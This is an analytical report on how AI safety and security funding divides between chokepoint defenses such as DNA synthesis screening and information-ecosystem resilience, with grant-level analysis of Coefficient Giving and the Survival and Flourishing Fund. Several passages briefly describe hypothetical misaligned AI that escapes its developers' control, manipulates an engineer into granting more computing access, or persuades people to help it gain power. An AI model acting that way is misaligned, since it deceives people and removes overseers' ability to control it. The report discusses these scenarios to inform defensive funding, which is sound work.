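# How AI safety and security funding divides between chokepoint defenses and information-ecosystem resilience

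## Two kinds of defense and how to count the money spent on them

Private foundations, governments and AI companies spend money to protect society against severe harm from artificial intelligence, such as an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that escapes its developers' control and gains power for itself. These protections fall into two broad kinds. Some guard a specific step that an attacker has to take, such as buying DNA. Others make a whole society harder to deceive, persuade or recruit. It is difficult to find out how much money goes to each kind, partly because few funders sort their spending this way.

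Companies that make DNA to order provide an example of the first kind of defense. Jason Gammack, who runs one of them, Ansa Biotechnologies, describes how they screen orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Before shipping an order, the company compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds something worrying, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decides whether to make the DNA. Occasionally it refuses the order. A flow chart in *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), by the US biotechnology commission NSCEB, ends with the company either shipping the order or refusing it, in which case it may also alert the authorities. A refusal can stop a plot to build a virus, as long as no other company fills the order.

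Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025 is a less clear-cut example of the second kind. Open sources suggest that Russia spent around $150 million trying to unseat the pro-Western government, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's lost battle in Moldova*. The Lowy Institute's *How Russia tried to manipulate Moldova's election* describes a fabricated video about illicit campaign financing, which spread through Russian-aligned platforms and influencers' accounts, and 1,347 fake TikTok accounts that generated 42 million interactions. The governing party still kept its majority. Re-Engaging's *How Moldova's democracy prevailed over Russian interference* reports that protests after the vote were small and that disinformation failed to mobilize wide opposition. No single gatekeeper ran the defense, and more than thirty organizations took part in the monitoring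 and rapid response that DFRLab's *Lessons on countering foreign manipulation from Moldova's 2025 elections* (2025) draws on.

Voters' skepticism of the campaign was probably one of several defenses that protected Moldova's election. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service credits the police and the executive, who shut down front organizations, detained people working for Russia and blocked illegal money. The German Marshall Fund's *Lessons in Resilience* (2025) credits civil society and the media alongside state institutions. Some of the money that protected the election was therefore in police budgets, where nobody would look for spending on public beliefs.

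### Chokepoint defenses

A *chokepoint defense* protects a step that an attacker must pass and that few actors control. Most of this work is in DNA synthesis screening, compute governance and cyber hardening.

*DNA synthesis screening* means that makers of synthetic DNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and the order gives a clue to the customer's intent. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes a comparison of DNA synthesis with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, that found none as promising. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. Many also keep records of orders. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening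 and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter in the magazine GEN, calls for the law to require both screening and recordkeeping, partly so that investigators can trace a threat whose separate pieces each looked harmless.

People in the field disagree about how widespread screening must be for a chokepoint to work. Gammack holds that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. IFP rejects this weakest-link view because an attacker who cannot tell which companies screen runs a risk with every order. In its model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, protection improves rapidly once the share passes 50–60%, and at about 80% a substantial fraction of attackers give up or get caught. The result depends on attackers not knowing who screens, and red teams (people who play the attacker as a test) have shown that a determined buyer can still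 get hazardous sequences. But if the model is roughly right, money spent bringing in the first few companies adds much less protection than money that helps move the industry past the halfway mark, a difference that spending totals alone do not show.

*Compute governance* means controlling or monitoring the chips and data centers that advanced AI needs. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which a handful of companies design and even fewer can manufacture. A government can therefore license chip exports, track where the chips go, or require data centers to report who rents them.

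*Cyber hardening* means making computer systems harder to break into. Engineers find and repair flaws in software, limit what each user and program can reach, and watch networks for intruders. The word "chokepoint" fits this field less well than the other two, because a hospital, a power company and an AI developer each have their own network with many ways in, and an intruder needs only one. Some chokepoints exist, such as software that thousands of organizations share, or the servers that hold a trained model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), but most of the money goes to defending a very large number of ordinary machines.

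Cyber hardening is a chokepoint defense because it blocks a particular technical step rather than influencing what people believe. It is also far more expensive than DNA screening, so any total for chokepoint defenses that includes it should list it separately. Otherwise, readers won't see that most of the total is cybersecurity spending.

### Information-ecosystem resilience and the persuasion route

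*Information-ecosystem resilience* is the capacity of a society's people, media and institutions to form accurate beliefs and resist manipulation, and the work that builds this capacity. This work includes *counter-influence work*, which is detecting, exposing and disrupting covert, usually foreign, campaigns to shape public opinion. The Moldovan police operations count as counter-influence work to the extent that they targeted Russia's covert campaign. *Epistemic security* is a closely related term for protecting the processes by which people and institutions come to know things, including from manipulation by AI.

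The work can vary widely between funders. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes AI systems that make forecasts, tools that flag dishonest tactics in a conversation, laws against harmful AI persuasion, and new organizations that would earn public trust by being right. A foreign ministry's counter-influence office would see few of these as part of its job. Chatbots are now part of the information ecosystem too, and they can spread falsehoods. In October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from a Russia-linked fake video about a US Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

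The *persuasion route* is a path to catastrophe in which an AI, or people using one, gains power mainly by persuading, manipulating or recruiting humans. An AI might talk an engineer into giving it access to more computers, build a following that acts on its behalf, or help a small group win over the officials who could have stopped them. This is narrower than disinformation. A fake video that loses a candidate some votes does harm, but it is part of the persuasion route only if it helps someone gain power on a catastrophic scale.

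Forethought argues for taking the route seriously because an AI that talks with people across the world, and learns from those conversations, could get far more practice at persuasion than any human has had. What people believe might then depend less on what is true and more on what the AI's controllers want. The same article also describes a risk of the defense. If people ask their AI assistants to shield them from persuasion, an assistant that does this faithfully could also shut out correct arguments.

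Each kind of defense can help against more than one kind of attack. Intruders often get into a network by fooling an employee, so resistance to manipulation helps protect the chokepoints. Limits on computing power would also restrain an AI that relied on persuasion. Better public reasoning may even reduce dangers that involve no manipulation. Forethought argues that most of the existential risk from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) comes from people underestimating a risk that turns out to be real, and that trusted advice would lower it. If so, total spending on the information ecosystem overstates how much is spent on protection against persuasion, because the same money also reduces other risks.

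### Three columns and two counts

Sorting the money requires three categories: chokepoint defenses, information-ecosystem resilience, and *general AI safety work*. The third includes alignment research (the study of how to give AI the goals its makers intend), tests of what models can do, AI policy, and the training of researchers. This work helps against every route, so counting it in either of the other categories would skew the comparison.

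A grant goes in the column that matches its stated purpose. Some grants are still hard to place, such as those for scalable oversight, which is research on how people can check the work of an AI that knows more than they do. Forethought includes it among methods for getting good advice from AI, while alignment researchers treat it as central to their field. These grants fit best in the general column unless the funder's stated aim is better public reasoning.

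There are also two ways to decide what goes into the columns in the first place. The *narrow count* includes only money that someone gives with the stated aim of reducing severe risks from AI. The *wide count* includes all money spent on an activity, whatever the motive, such as a country's whole civilian cybersecurity budget. A small invented budget shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that one country has these five items of spending in a year:

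| Item | Column | Amount | In the narrow count? | In the wide count? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Foundation grant for DNA screening, to prevent AI-assisted attacks | Chokepoint | $6 million | Yes | Yes |
| Foundation grant for tools that flag AI manipulation | Information ecosystem | $2 million | Yes | Yes |
| Foundation grants for alignment research | General AI safety | $12 million | Yes | Yes |
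| Government's civilian cybersecurity budget | Chokepoint | $300 million | No | Yes |
| Government's counter-influence office | Information ecosystem | $15 million | No | Yes |

On the narrow count, chokepoint defenses get $6 million and the information ecosystem gets $2 million, a ratio of 3 to 1. On the wide count, the figures are $306 million and $17 million, or 18 to 1. The two ratios for the same country differ only because the wide count includes more spending. Moving the alignment grants into the chokepoint column, perhaps because they are "technical", would change the narrow ratio to 9 to 1.

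The wide count also lacks a clear boundary. Suppose the country also pays $400 million a year for a public broadcaster. Good journalism surely helps people form accurate beliefs, and including the broadcaster would raise the information total to $417 million, above the chokepoint total. Including schools would raise it further. The cybersecurity budget has a similar problem, since much of it goes to stopping ordinary thieves. A fair wide count has to use about equally broad criteria for both categories, and it should name any single item large enough to reverse the result.

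The narrow count measures what people who worry about AI catastrophe choose to fund. The wide count is closer to the total defense an attacker would face, but much of the money in it is only loosely connected to AI. Neither count is the correct one, so anyone who claims that one kind of defense gets too little should state which count they are using.

### Pledges, payments and money that appears twice

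Even a correctly categorized figure can mislead if it combines pledges, commitments and payments. A pledge is a public promise, often with no recipient yet, a commitment is an agreement with a particular recipient, and a payment is money that has left the funder's account. These amounts can differ widely. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for charitable grants, cites press reporting that the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs by late September 2026 and paid out nearly $200 million.

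Funders do not always pay what they pledge. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund, a foundation, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that the plan seems not to have materialized. An older tally, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, warns that the total for the FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, may be too high if many of its grants went unpaid. It is safest to use payments where a funder publishes them, and otherwise to label the figure as a pledge or commitment.

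Multi-year funding should be divided across the years it covers. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years, which Manifund converts to roughly €7–17 million a year. If the $6 million screening grant in the invented budget covers three years, only $2 million counts toward this year. The narrow ratio then falls from 3:1 to 1:1, while the wide ratio hardly changes.

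Gifts of computing time should be counted separately from cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, but no one can pay salaries with it, and it probably costs Nvidia less than the stated value because Nvidia makes the chips.

Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of AI safety, invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Counting both the investment and the donated shares would count the same money twice. We therefore count only the cash invested as defense funding, in the column that fits the company's work.

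Regranting causes the more common kind of double counting. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes hundreds of small grants itself. Listing both organizations' giving at full value counts some of the dollars twice, and Manifund warns that its table may do this. Manifund adds that the repeats should not change the overall picture much, which seems right for a total of hundreds of millions of dollars. But one repeated grant could be a noticeable share of the information column.

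### What the public data can and cannot separate

The most ambitious public record of these grants is Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026. According to *Announcing Trace*, at launch it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003, in over 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients. By November 1, Manifund put the total at $3.5 billion and the number of grants at over 4,900. The increase of a quarter in about two months may come partly from newly found records, so it isn't a reliable measure of growth in giving.

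Automated programs collect most of the entries from funders' grant pages, US tax filings and older databases. Where a funder does not report its donations, Manifund enters its best guess as a lump sum, marked as an estimate. This is better than leaving a blank, which would amount to a guess of zero, but a lump sum does not show the individual grants. Trace lists $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for urgent projects, but itemizes only 9% of it. The other $43 million or so cannot be sorted into the three columns with confidence.

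Published grant lists are also incomplete. In July 2026, Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to an organization called Resolution, a sum larger than hundreds of small grants combined. Manifund found that the grant was missing from Coefficient's own public database, which is one of Trace's sources.

Trace lets users break down funding by cause area, which could help compare the two kinds of defense if persuasion or epistemics has its own category. Neither the launch post nor Manifund's notes on method lists the categories. Manifund also says that AI assigns most of the labels and that they may be inaccurate, so someone would still have to read the grants to get a reliable figure for the information ecosystem.

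People have done this by hand for single funders. For *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analyst looked briefly at the websites of 89 organizations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended for money, and assigned each to one or two cause areas. This method is quick and others can check it, but it classifies organizations rather than grants. A policy institute with one small project on AI manipulation might be counted entirely as AI safety, or have too much of its grant credited to epistemics. These choices matter when a category's total is small. Moving $1 million of the alignment money in the invented budget to the information ecosystem would cut the narrow ratio from 3:1 to 2:1.

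Grant databases are also of little use for the wide count. Trace includes grants from Britain's AI Security Institute, but it focuses on AI safety, which doesn't cover national budgets for cybersecurity or counter-influence work. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* leaves academic grants and AI companies' own spending out of its chart of main funders, so its figures are probably too low. The missing government amounts have to come from budget documents, and the missing company amounts from whatever the companies choose to disclose, which is often a headline pledge with no breakdown.

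## Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends grants on behalf of wealthy donors. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also gives through other funds. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that it has given $7 billion to date and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, across causes that include global health and farm animal welfare. More than half of the 2026 money now seems likely to go to AI and biosecurity.

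Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, gives these totals:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected for the full year) | Over $150 million (by September) |

Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people for the work. The AI figure for 2026 depends heavily on a few very large grants. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, chief executive Alexander Berger had warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

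The AI totals are commitments, some of which cover several years. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three. Together, the two grants total more than $138 million, or about $58 million a year if each is spread evenly. If Coefficient counts each grant in full on approval, as the word "commit" suggests, much of the 2026 total will pay for work in 2027 and 2028.

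Berger's letter puts spending on technical AI safety at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If the letter and the September post use the same categories, the remainder, which covers security and fieldbuilding, rose from about $122 million to $194 million. Coefficient's totals do not break that remainder down further. It includes whatever Coefficient spends on protecting AI companies' systems from intruders, which is a chokepoint defense, and fellowships and training courses, which are not.

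### Why the public database gives different figures

The sums in Coefficient's public database of grants do not match its announcements. Manifund added up the entries for 2025 and found 189 grants worth $324.3 million in the AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI. A second fund, for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, had 43 grants worth $85.0 million.

The first figure is lower than the announced $351 million, even though the fund also pays for work outside technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Adding the second fund gives $409 million, which is Manifund's estimate of Coefficient's AI safety giving that year. That estimate may be too high, because a fund for catastrophic risks in general can also pay for other work.

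The gap is much wider for 2026. By November 1, Manifund had counted $287 million for the two funds, less than Coefficient had committed in August alone. Its database lacked three grants totaling at least $240 million: $160 million to Resolution, Redwood's new grant, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

Part of the problem is that Coefficient adds grants long after it approves them, and it may never add some of them. It also seems to move grants between years or funds. The 2025 total for the catastrophic-risks fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks.

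The announcements are therefore a better guide to how much Coefficient gives, while the database is better for finding out what particular grants are for. Neither is enough to sort all the 2026 money by purpose. If a database search turns up few grants on persuasion, that is fairly good evidence about 2024 but weak evidence about the past six months.

### Where the largest AI grants go

The biggest AI grants Coefficient has announced this year all fit best in the general column. Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organization, aims to scale up rigorous alignment research. Its grant and those to Redwood, Epoch and Tsimerman's institute total about $308 million.

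These organizations may well reduce the risk from persuasion. An aligned AI would not want to manipulate anyone into giving it power, and Redwood's work on control could limit what a misaligned one does. But this work would also help against an AI that attacked computer networks or designed a virus.

Epoch is harder to classify than the others, but it seems to fit better in the general column. Its subject is narrow, and its benchmarks and data serve researchers and officials working on every kind of AI risk. However, Coefficient describes it as a public source of truth on the trajectory of AI, which sounds a lot like helping society form accurate beliefs. The choice matters because Epoch's grant is several times larger than everything Coefficient is known to have set aside for reasoning and persuasion.

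### How much of the biosecurity money is for DNA screening

It would be easy to put all of the $150 million for biosecurity in the chokepoint column. Most of it probably doesn't belong there. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), a biosecurity call that closed in May, sets out four categories of work and gives 28 examples of projects the team might like to fund. Counting the examples that concern DNA synthesis screening gives a rough idea of its place in the program:

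| Category | Typical work | Example projects | On DNA screening |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Transmission suppression | Respirators, air filters, disinfectant vapors | 6 | 0 |
| Technical safeguards and governance | Tests of whether AI helps people make pathogens, detection of misuse, DNA screening | 7 | 1 |
| Policy and advocacy | Screening laws, equipment stockpiles, rules on mirror bacteria | 10 | 1 |
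| Field-building | Fellowships, training, events, journalism | 5 | 0 |

Mirror bacteria, which appear throughout the call, are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize these bacteria. One of the two screening projects would use AI to speed up defenses, for example by patching vulnerabilities in screening systems. The other would advocate for laws requiring screening and customer checks.

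Coefficient didn't give dollar amounts for the four categories, so the examples can't be converted into dollars with any confidence. If the money were split in the same proportions as the examples, about 7% of $150 million, or $11 million, would go to screening. The true share could easily be half or twice that.

The protective equipment and air cleaning belong in neither column. A respirator works after someone has released a pathogen, so it does not block a step toward building one. Berger's letter describes a four-part plan against engineered pandemics: protective equipment, hardened buildings, systems that detect unknown pathogens, and rapid medical countermeasures. The plan does not include screening and is mostly about surviving an attack that prevention has failed to stop. Tests of what AI models can do go in the general column, as they do elsewhere.

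Individual grants for screening are also small. The largest published grant specifically for screening appears to be the $890,000 over three years that Open Philanthropy gave the MIT Media Lab in 2020 for research on screening orders securely. Some support also reached SecureDNA, a free screening system, through grants to the nonprofit SecureBio, which total about $9.4 million according to Cairn Wiki. But SecureBio also does other work, and Open Philanthropy gave it $3.43 million, nearly four times the MIT grant, for a single program that looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material.

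Even if all of the SecureBio money had gone to screening, it and the MIT grant would total about $10 million over several years. Coefficient says it has made hundreds of millions of dollars in biosecurity grants to date, so screening would account for at most 5% of that, unless there are large screening grants missing from the public record.

IBBIS, a nonprofit that offers DNA makers an open-source screening tool, has had to seek funding outside Coefficient Giving. In its Manifund application, it reports raising money over the past year mainly from Sentinel Bio. Almost none of that money supports developing the tool or getting companies to use it.

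Coefficient may still consider screening important. Screening software is cheap compared with a national stockpile of respirators, and the main obstacle may be that no law requires companies to use it. If a few million dollars of advocacy produced such a law, it could achieve more than a much larger sum spent on better software.

### Information security and compute governance

Coefficient's explicit grants for information security are smaller still. One grant of $223,134 went to the AI company Conjecture for a four-week course on securing advanced AI systems, according to Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Cybersecurity Bootcamp*. That is about $11,000 for each of twenty participants. Open Philanthropy also gave Effective Altruism Israel $139,228 for a pilot program to develop information security talent.

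A much larger grant could fit in either column. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records $10,943,400 over two years for testing advanced models inside secure enclaves. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. An outside tester could use one to examine a company's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the company.

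The grant's stated purpose is evaluation, so it belongs in the general column. But the same technology might one day let inspectors check what a data center is doing without learning its secrets, which would make it useful for compute governance. Counting the grant there would increase the total of Coefficient's explicit screening and security grants almost tenfold.

Compute governance would also have fitted within Coefficient's call for proposals on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. In the closing notice, which Granted AI reproduces, Coefficient said it wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. It still expected its giving to AI governance to grow during the year, so the closing looks more like a change in how it finds projects than a retreat from the subject.

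### Grants on persuasion, forecasting and reasoning

The sorting rule for this column has to be fairly generous. It covers any grant whose stated subject is AI's influence on what people believe, or tools and institutions that help people reason well, including forecasting. It also covers tests of how persuasive AI models are because, unlike most model tests, they bear mainly on one route. It excludes general publicity about the dangers of AI.

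The clearest example is a $470,731 grant from Open Philanthropy to the University of California, San Diego, where Benjamin Bergen's team is measuring how well language models can change people's minds in free conversation. In some experiments, a model tries to get players to cooperate or to betray each other in classic games. In others, it negotiates over how to divide resources while pursuing a hidden goal. The hidden-goal experiments come closest to the persuasion route because they test whether an AI can achieve a goal that the people it negotiates with don't know about. Coefficient has also funded research at Yale on how language models might shift voters' political attitudes.

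Both projects measure the danger but do not themselves protect anyone from it. Open Philanthropy aimed more directly at a remedy with a tiny grant of $21,060 for a workshop on using AI to improve epistemics. It filed the grant under growing the community of people who work on catastrophic risks.

Coefficient Giving has a forecasting team, and its call for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning is the closest thing it has to a program in this area. It planned to award $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. It expected to fund more projects on forecasting than on other kinds of reasoning because it had a clearer idea of what good forecasting tools would look like. A tool that predicts the chance of a war could improve a government's decisions, but it would do little to protect someone from gradual persuasion by a chatbot.

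In the same call, Coefficient writes that it seriously considered whether such tools might accidentally speed up AI progress, for example by producing useful training data. The concern is reasonable because an AI that reasons well about difficult questions is useful for many other purposes, so work on epistemic tools is harder to separate from general AI progress than work on respirators is.

Keyword searches can mislead in this area. For example, an older call from Coefficient Giving on the real-world effects of language models mentions the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. That was a forecasting competition in which people tried to persuade one another about the size of various risks, and it had little to do with persuasion by AI.

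None of Coefficient's announced totals includes a line for persuasion or epistemics, so a comparison has to rest on the handful of grants and calls with an explicit purpose. Its result depends on where two large items go:

| What the comparison includes | Chokepoint defenses | Information-ecosystem resilience |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published grants with an explicit purpose and sum | $1.3 million | $0.5 million |
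| The same, plus the planned forecasting and reasoning grants | $1.3 million | $8.5–10.5 million |
| The same, plus OpenMined as a chokepoint defense | $12.2 million | $8.5–10.5 million |
| The same, plus Epoch as information-ecosystem work | $12.2 million | $76–78 million |

These sums come from different years, and the forecasting figure is planned spending rather than grants already made. The table also leaves out SecureBio, whose screening work has no separate figure. The table probably understates chokepoint funding more than information funding, because Coefficient has a biosecurity team with over $150 million to give and counts security among its main areas of AI work. Still, both kinds of defense get small sums compared with general AI safety work, where one grant to Resolution is larger than all the items in the table combined. This does not fit well with the familiar view that Coefficient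 funds chokepoints heavily and neglects everything else.

Berger came closest to explaining the low spending on this side when Smith asked him why Coefficient doesn't invest more in American democracy, given that its donors' wealth depends on a functioning one. Berger answered that Coefficient does spend on the country, but that American democracy is less neglected than other causes, which have fewer organizations and less support.

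That answer works for voter registration or local journalism, which have many other donors, but less well for defenses against an AI that persuades people to give it power, because very few organizations work on them. Work on these defenses should look attractive by Berger's test if Coefficient thinks the risk is large enough and that someone could do something useful about it.

Coefficient can open new programs on the effects of AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes one worth $10–30 million, on what advanced AI will mean for health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. The suggested topics include job losses, clinical trials and how to set priorities in global health, but not manipulation or the quality of public information.

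### What Coefficient is asking founders to build

In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, published in late 2025, the head of Coefficient's AI governance and policy team listed large gaps in the field. Several concern chokepoints, including the need for software that would let companies develop and run models entirely inside protected computing environments, and for routers that would detect and block attempts to steal model weights. Another is the need for technology to verify that countries are keeping to AI treaties, which would probably involve monitoring chips or data centers.

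The list does not include persuasion or epistemics. The nearest item is tools for spotting dangerous AI behavior "in the wild", among ordinary users. Such tools could catch a chatbot manipulating people, but they could equally be meant for one that deletes files or cheats on its tasks. The list ends with a note that there are many more gaps, so the omission of persuasion is not a rejection of it. At least one Coefficient grantmaker has also publicly called, in a personal capacity, for new AI fact-checking tools.

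In September 2026 Coefficient turned the search for founders into a standing program. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to start ambitious organizations that reduce the risks of advanced AI. Coefficient will pay a bounty for referring a successful founder, send out talent scouts and hold pitch days. It offers funding in three stages, from $200,000 for a new idea to more than $200 million for an organization ready to operate at scale.

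Tailwind's models, such as aviation accident investigators and company auditors, come from other industries. An organization that investigated cases of AI manipulation and published its findings would fit that pattern well. So would one of Forethought's favorite ideas, an organization that starts using AI now to investigate important questions.

A founder could propose a plan like this even if it isn't on Coefficient Giving's list of initiatives endorsed by its grantmakers. In *Build something important*, which introduces the list, Coefficient writes that the list isn't close to comprehensive and that Coefficient would be excited to fund many ideas missing from it. But it filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic AI risk, so someone proposing a fact-checking service would have to explain how the service helps prevent a catastrophe, not only how it reduces false claims online.

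### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient writes that staff time is the main limit on its impact, although it also turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams, so a billion dollars a year works out to about $23 million per person. Coefficient has tried to save time by making bigger grants and requiring fewer approvals. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Tsimerman's $10 million came through 12 days after the first conversation.

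Coefficient has a lot of money but not enough staff to give it away, even though several well-known AI safety groups could probably each use another $10 million tomorrow. This is partly because Coefficient does not want to fund everything that would do some good, and it can't reinvestigate every grantee each time one finds a new use for money. Its staff also spend much of their time creating new organizations. A grantmaker has to decide what the organization should do, find someone able to run it, and persuade that person to leave another job. Berger writes that this takes far more work per dollar at the beginning than renewing an existing grant.

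Fields with few organizations are at a particular disadvantage here. In 2026 Coefficient expected a newly hired AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Suppose this person instead spends the year finding founders for four groups that will defend people against AI manipulation, and gives each group $1 million. Counting only that year, the groups would have to do more than seven times as much good per dollar to match the grants that nobody had time to make.

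The comparison can look very different over a longer period. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project run by students affiliated with Stanford. It became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. It is hard to know whether a group working on persuasion could grow like this, because hardly anyone has tried to build one on that scale.

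The shortage also makes Coefficient's spending an unreliable guide to its priorities. It may give little for defenses against persuasion because its staff think the risk is small or the defenses would not work, or because it received few good proposals and had nobody free to look for more. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gives the lack of promising applications as the main reason most useful activities have no significant project behind them.

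Funders also need someone to turn a general worry into a plan they can act on. Several of Coefficient's longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy left in 2025. Berger writes that he is glad such work continues at places like Forethought, but he increasingly needs researchers who can translate it into grantmaking. Forethought published its ideas for protecting public reasoning in January 2024. If what is missing is a founder, or a grantmaker with a few months to find one, another $10 million from a new donor would not do much by itself.

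## Other private funders: AI safety donors, reasoning tools and democracy foundations

Some donors have partly avoided Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers by asking outsiders to judge applications part-time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded since 2019 by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, works this way. According to Manifund, SFF used twelve part-time evaluators in its main 2026 round and recommended $63.13 million in funding.

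Much smaller sums go to people building AI tools for better reasoning. Large foundations also fund journalism and democracy work, but they don't describe it as AI safety. Including their money would greatly increase the total for information-ecosystem resilience.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF's evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate how much good every applicant would do with another dollar, and how that changes as the grant grows. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, depending on how much he wants to defer to each. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the budget, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

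An unusual project can get money this way without convincing every recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $100,000 each for the Open Memetics Institute, which studies how ideas spread, and the Plurality Institute, which works on technology for cooperation. All the money came from the three recommenders in the Freedom Track, and none came from the six in the main track.

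A hand count of the 2025 round puts about $29.4 million in AI and $2.6 million in biosecurity, out of $34.2 million. Forecasting and memetics are in a leftover category of about $2.1 million, next to fertility and longevity, so these totals say little about the information ecosystem. The individual grants are more useful:

| Recipient | Main work | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---:|
| SecureDNA | Free DNA screening system | $1,500,000 |
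| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Support for reporters who cover AI | $783,000 |
| SecureBio | Biosecurity, including some screening | $754,000 |
| Metaculus | Public forecasting platform | $750,000 |
| CivAI | Demonstrations of what AI can do | $600,000 |
| Center for Humane Technology | Campaigns on technology's social effects | $468,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Public participation in decisions about AI | $195,000 |
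| Sage Future | Forecasting tools and explanations of AI | $170,000 |
| Open Memetics Institute | How ideas spread | $100,000 |
| Plurality Institute | Technology for cooperation | $100,000 |

Metaculus, Sage Future, the AI & Democracy Foundation and the two small institutes fit the information column under the rule used for Coefficient. Together they got about $1.3 million, or 4% of the round. The Tarbell Center, CivAI and the Center for Humane Technology are harder to classify. CivAI's demonstrations, for example, might make people warier of convincing fakes, but they also publicize the dangers of AI, and the rule excludes that kind of publicity. Including all three raises the total to $3.2 million, or 9%.

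DNA screening got $1.5 million through SecureDNA, or $2.3 million if all of SecureBio's grant also went to screening. The two kinds of defense therefore received roughly equal amounts from SFF in 2025. Almost all the grants are for general support, though, and none has AI persuasion as its stated purpose.

SFF's biosecurity money is also much more concentrated on screening than Coefficient's. Nearly all of SFF's went to SecureDNA and SecureBio, and the SecureDNA grant is about 70% larger than Coefficient's largest published grant specifically for screening.

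Compute governance did even better in 2024, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) held a separate $4.1 million round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. These mechanisms, built into AI chips, could enforce agreed limits on how people use the chips or let an inspector check that users comply. SFF has not held a comparable round for defenses against manipulation.

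About $9.7 million of the 2025 money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Among the groups in the information column, only the Tarbell Center had a matching pledge, which made up $200,000 of its $783,000 grant.

The 2026 round was nearly twice as large, partly because Coefficient's donor Dustin Moskovitz is contributing $29.03 million alongside Tallinn's $34.10 million. If information-ecosystem work kept its 2025 share, it would get $2.4–5.8 million, but a second funder with different views could easily have changed that share.

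Tallinn's published priorities include data center certification, off-switches and controls built into hardware, all of which could support compute governance. They also include labels for AI and AI assistance for human intelligence, which are closer to epistemic security. SFF has announced a prize of $5–20 million for the first inspections between leading AI companies, aimed at risks such as leaks from a laboratory or an AI escaping its test environment. Even at $5 million, the prize would exceed the most generous count of SFF's information grants in 2025.

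Tallinn and Moskovitz are also two of the main donors to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a similar process and expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. One of the few recipients publicly known so far is Manifold Markets, a prediction market, which is getting $275,000. The two donors' money isn't counted twice as long as each fund reports only its own grants. But the number of funds makes the field look more diverse than it is, and a group that wants to work on AI manipulation may find that several of the funds it applies to depend on the same few people.

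### Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and GTR

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors but also runs its own funds. Manifund credits it with $60 million for AI safety in 2025 and expects $200 million in 2026, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Longview's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, but Longview does not publish a dollar figure for the fund or a breakdown by type of defense.

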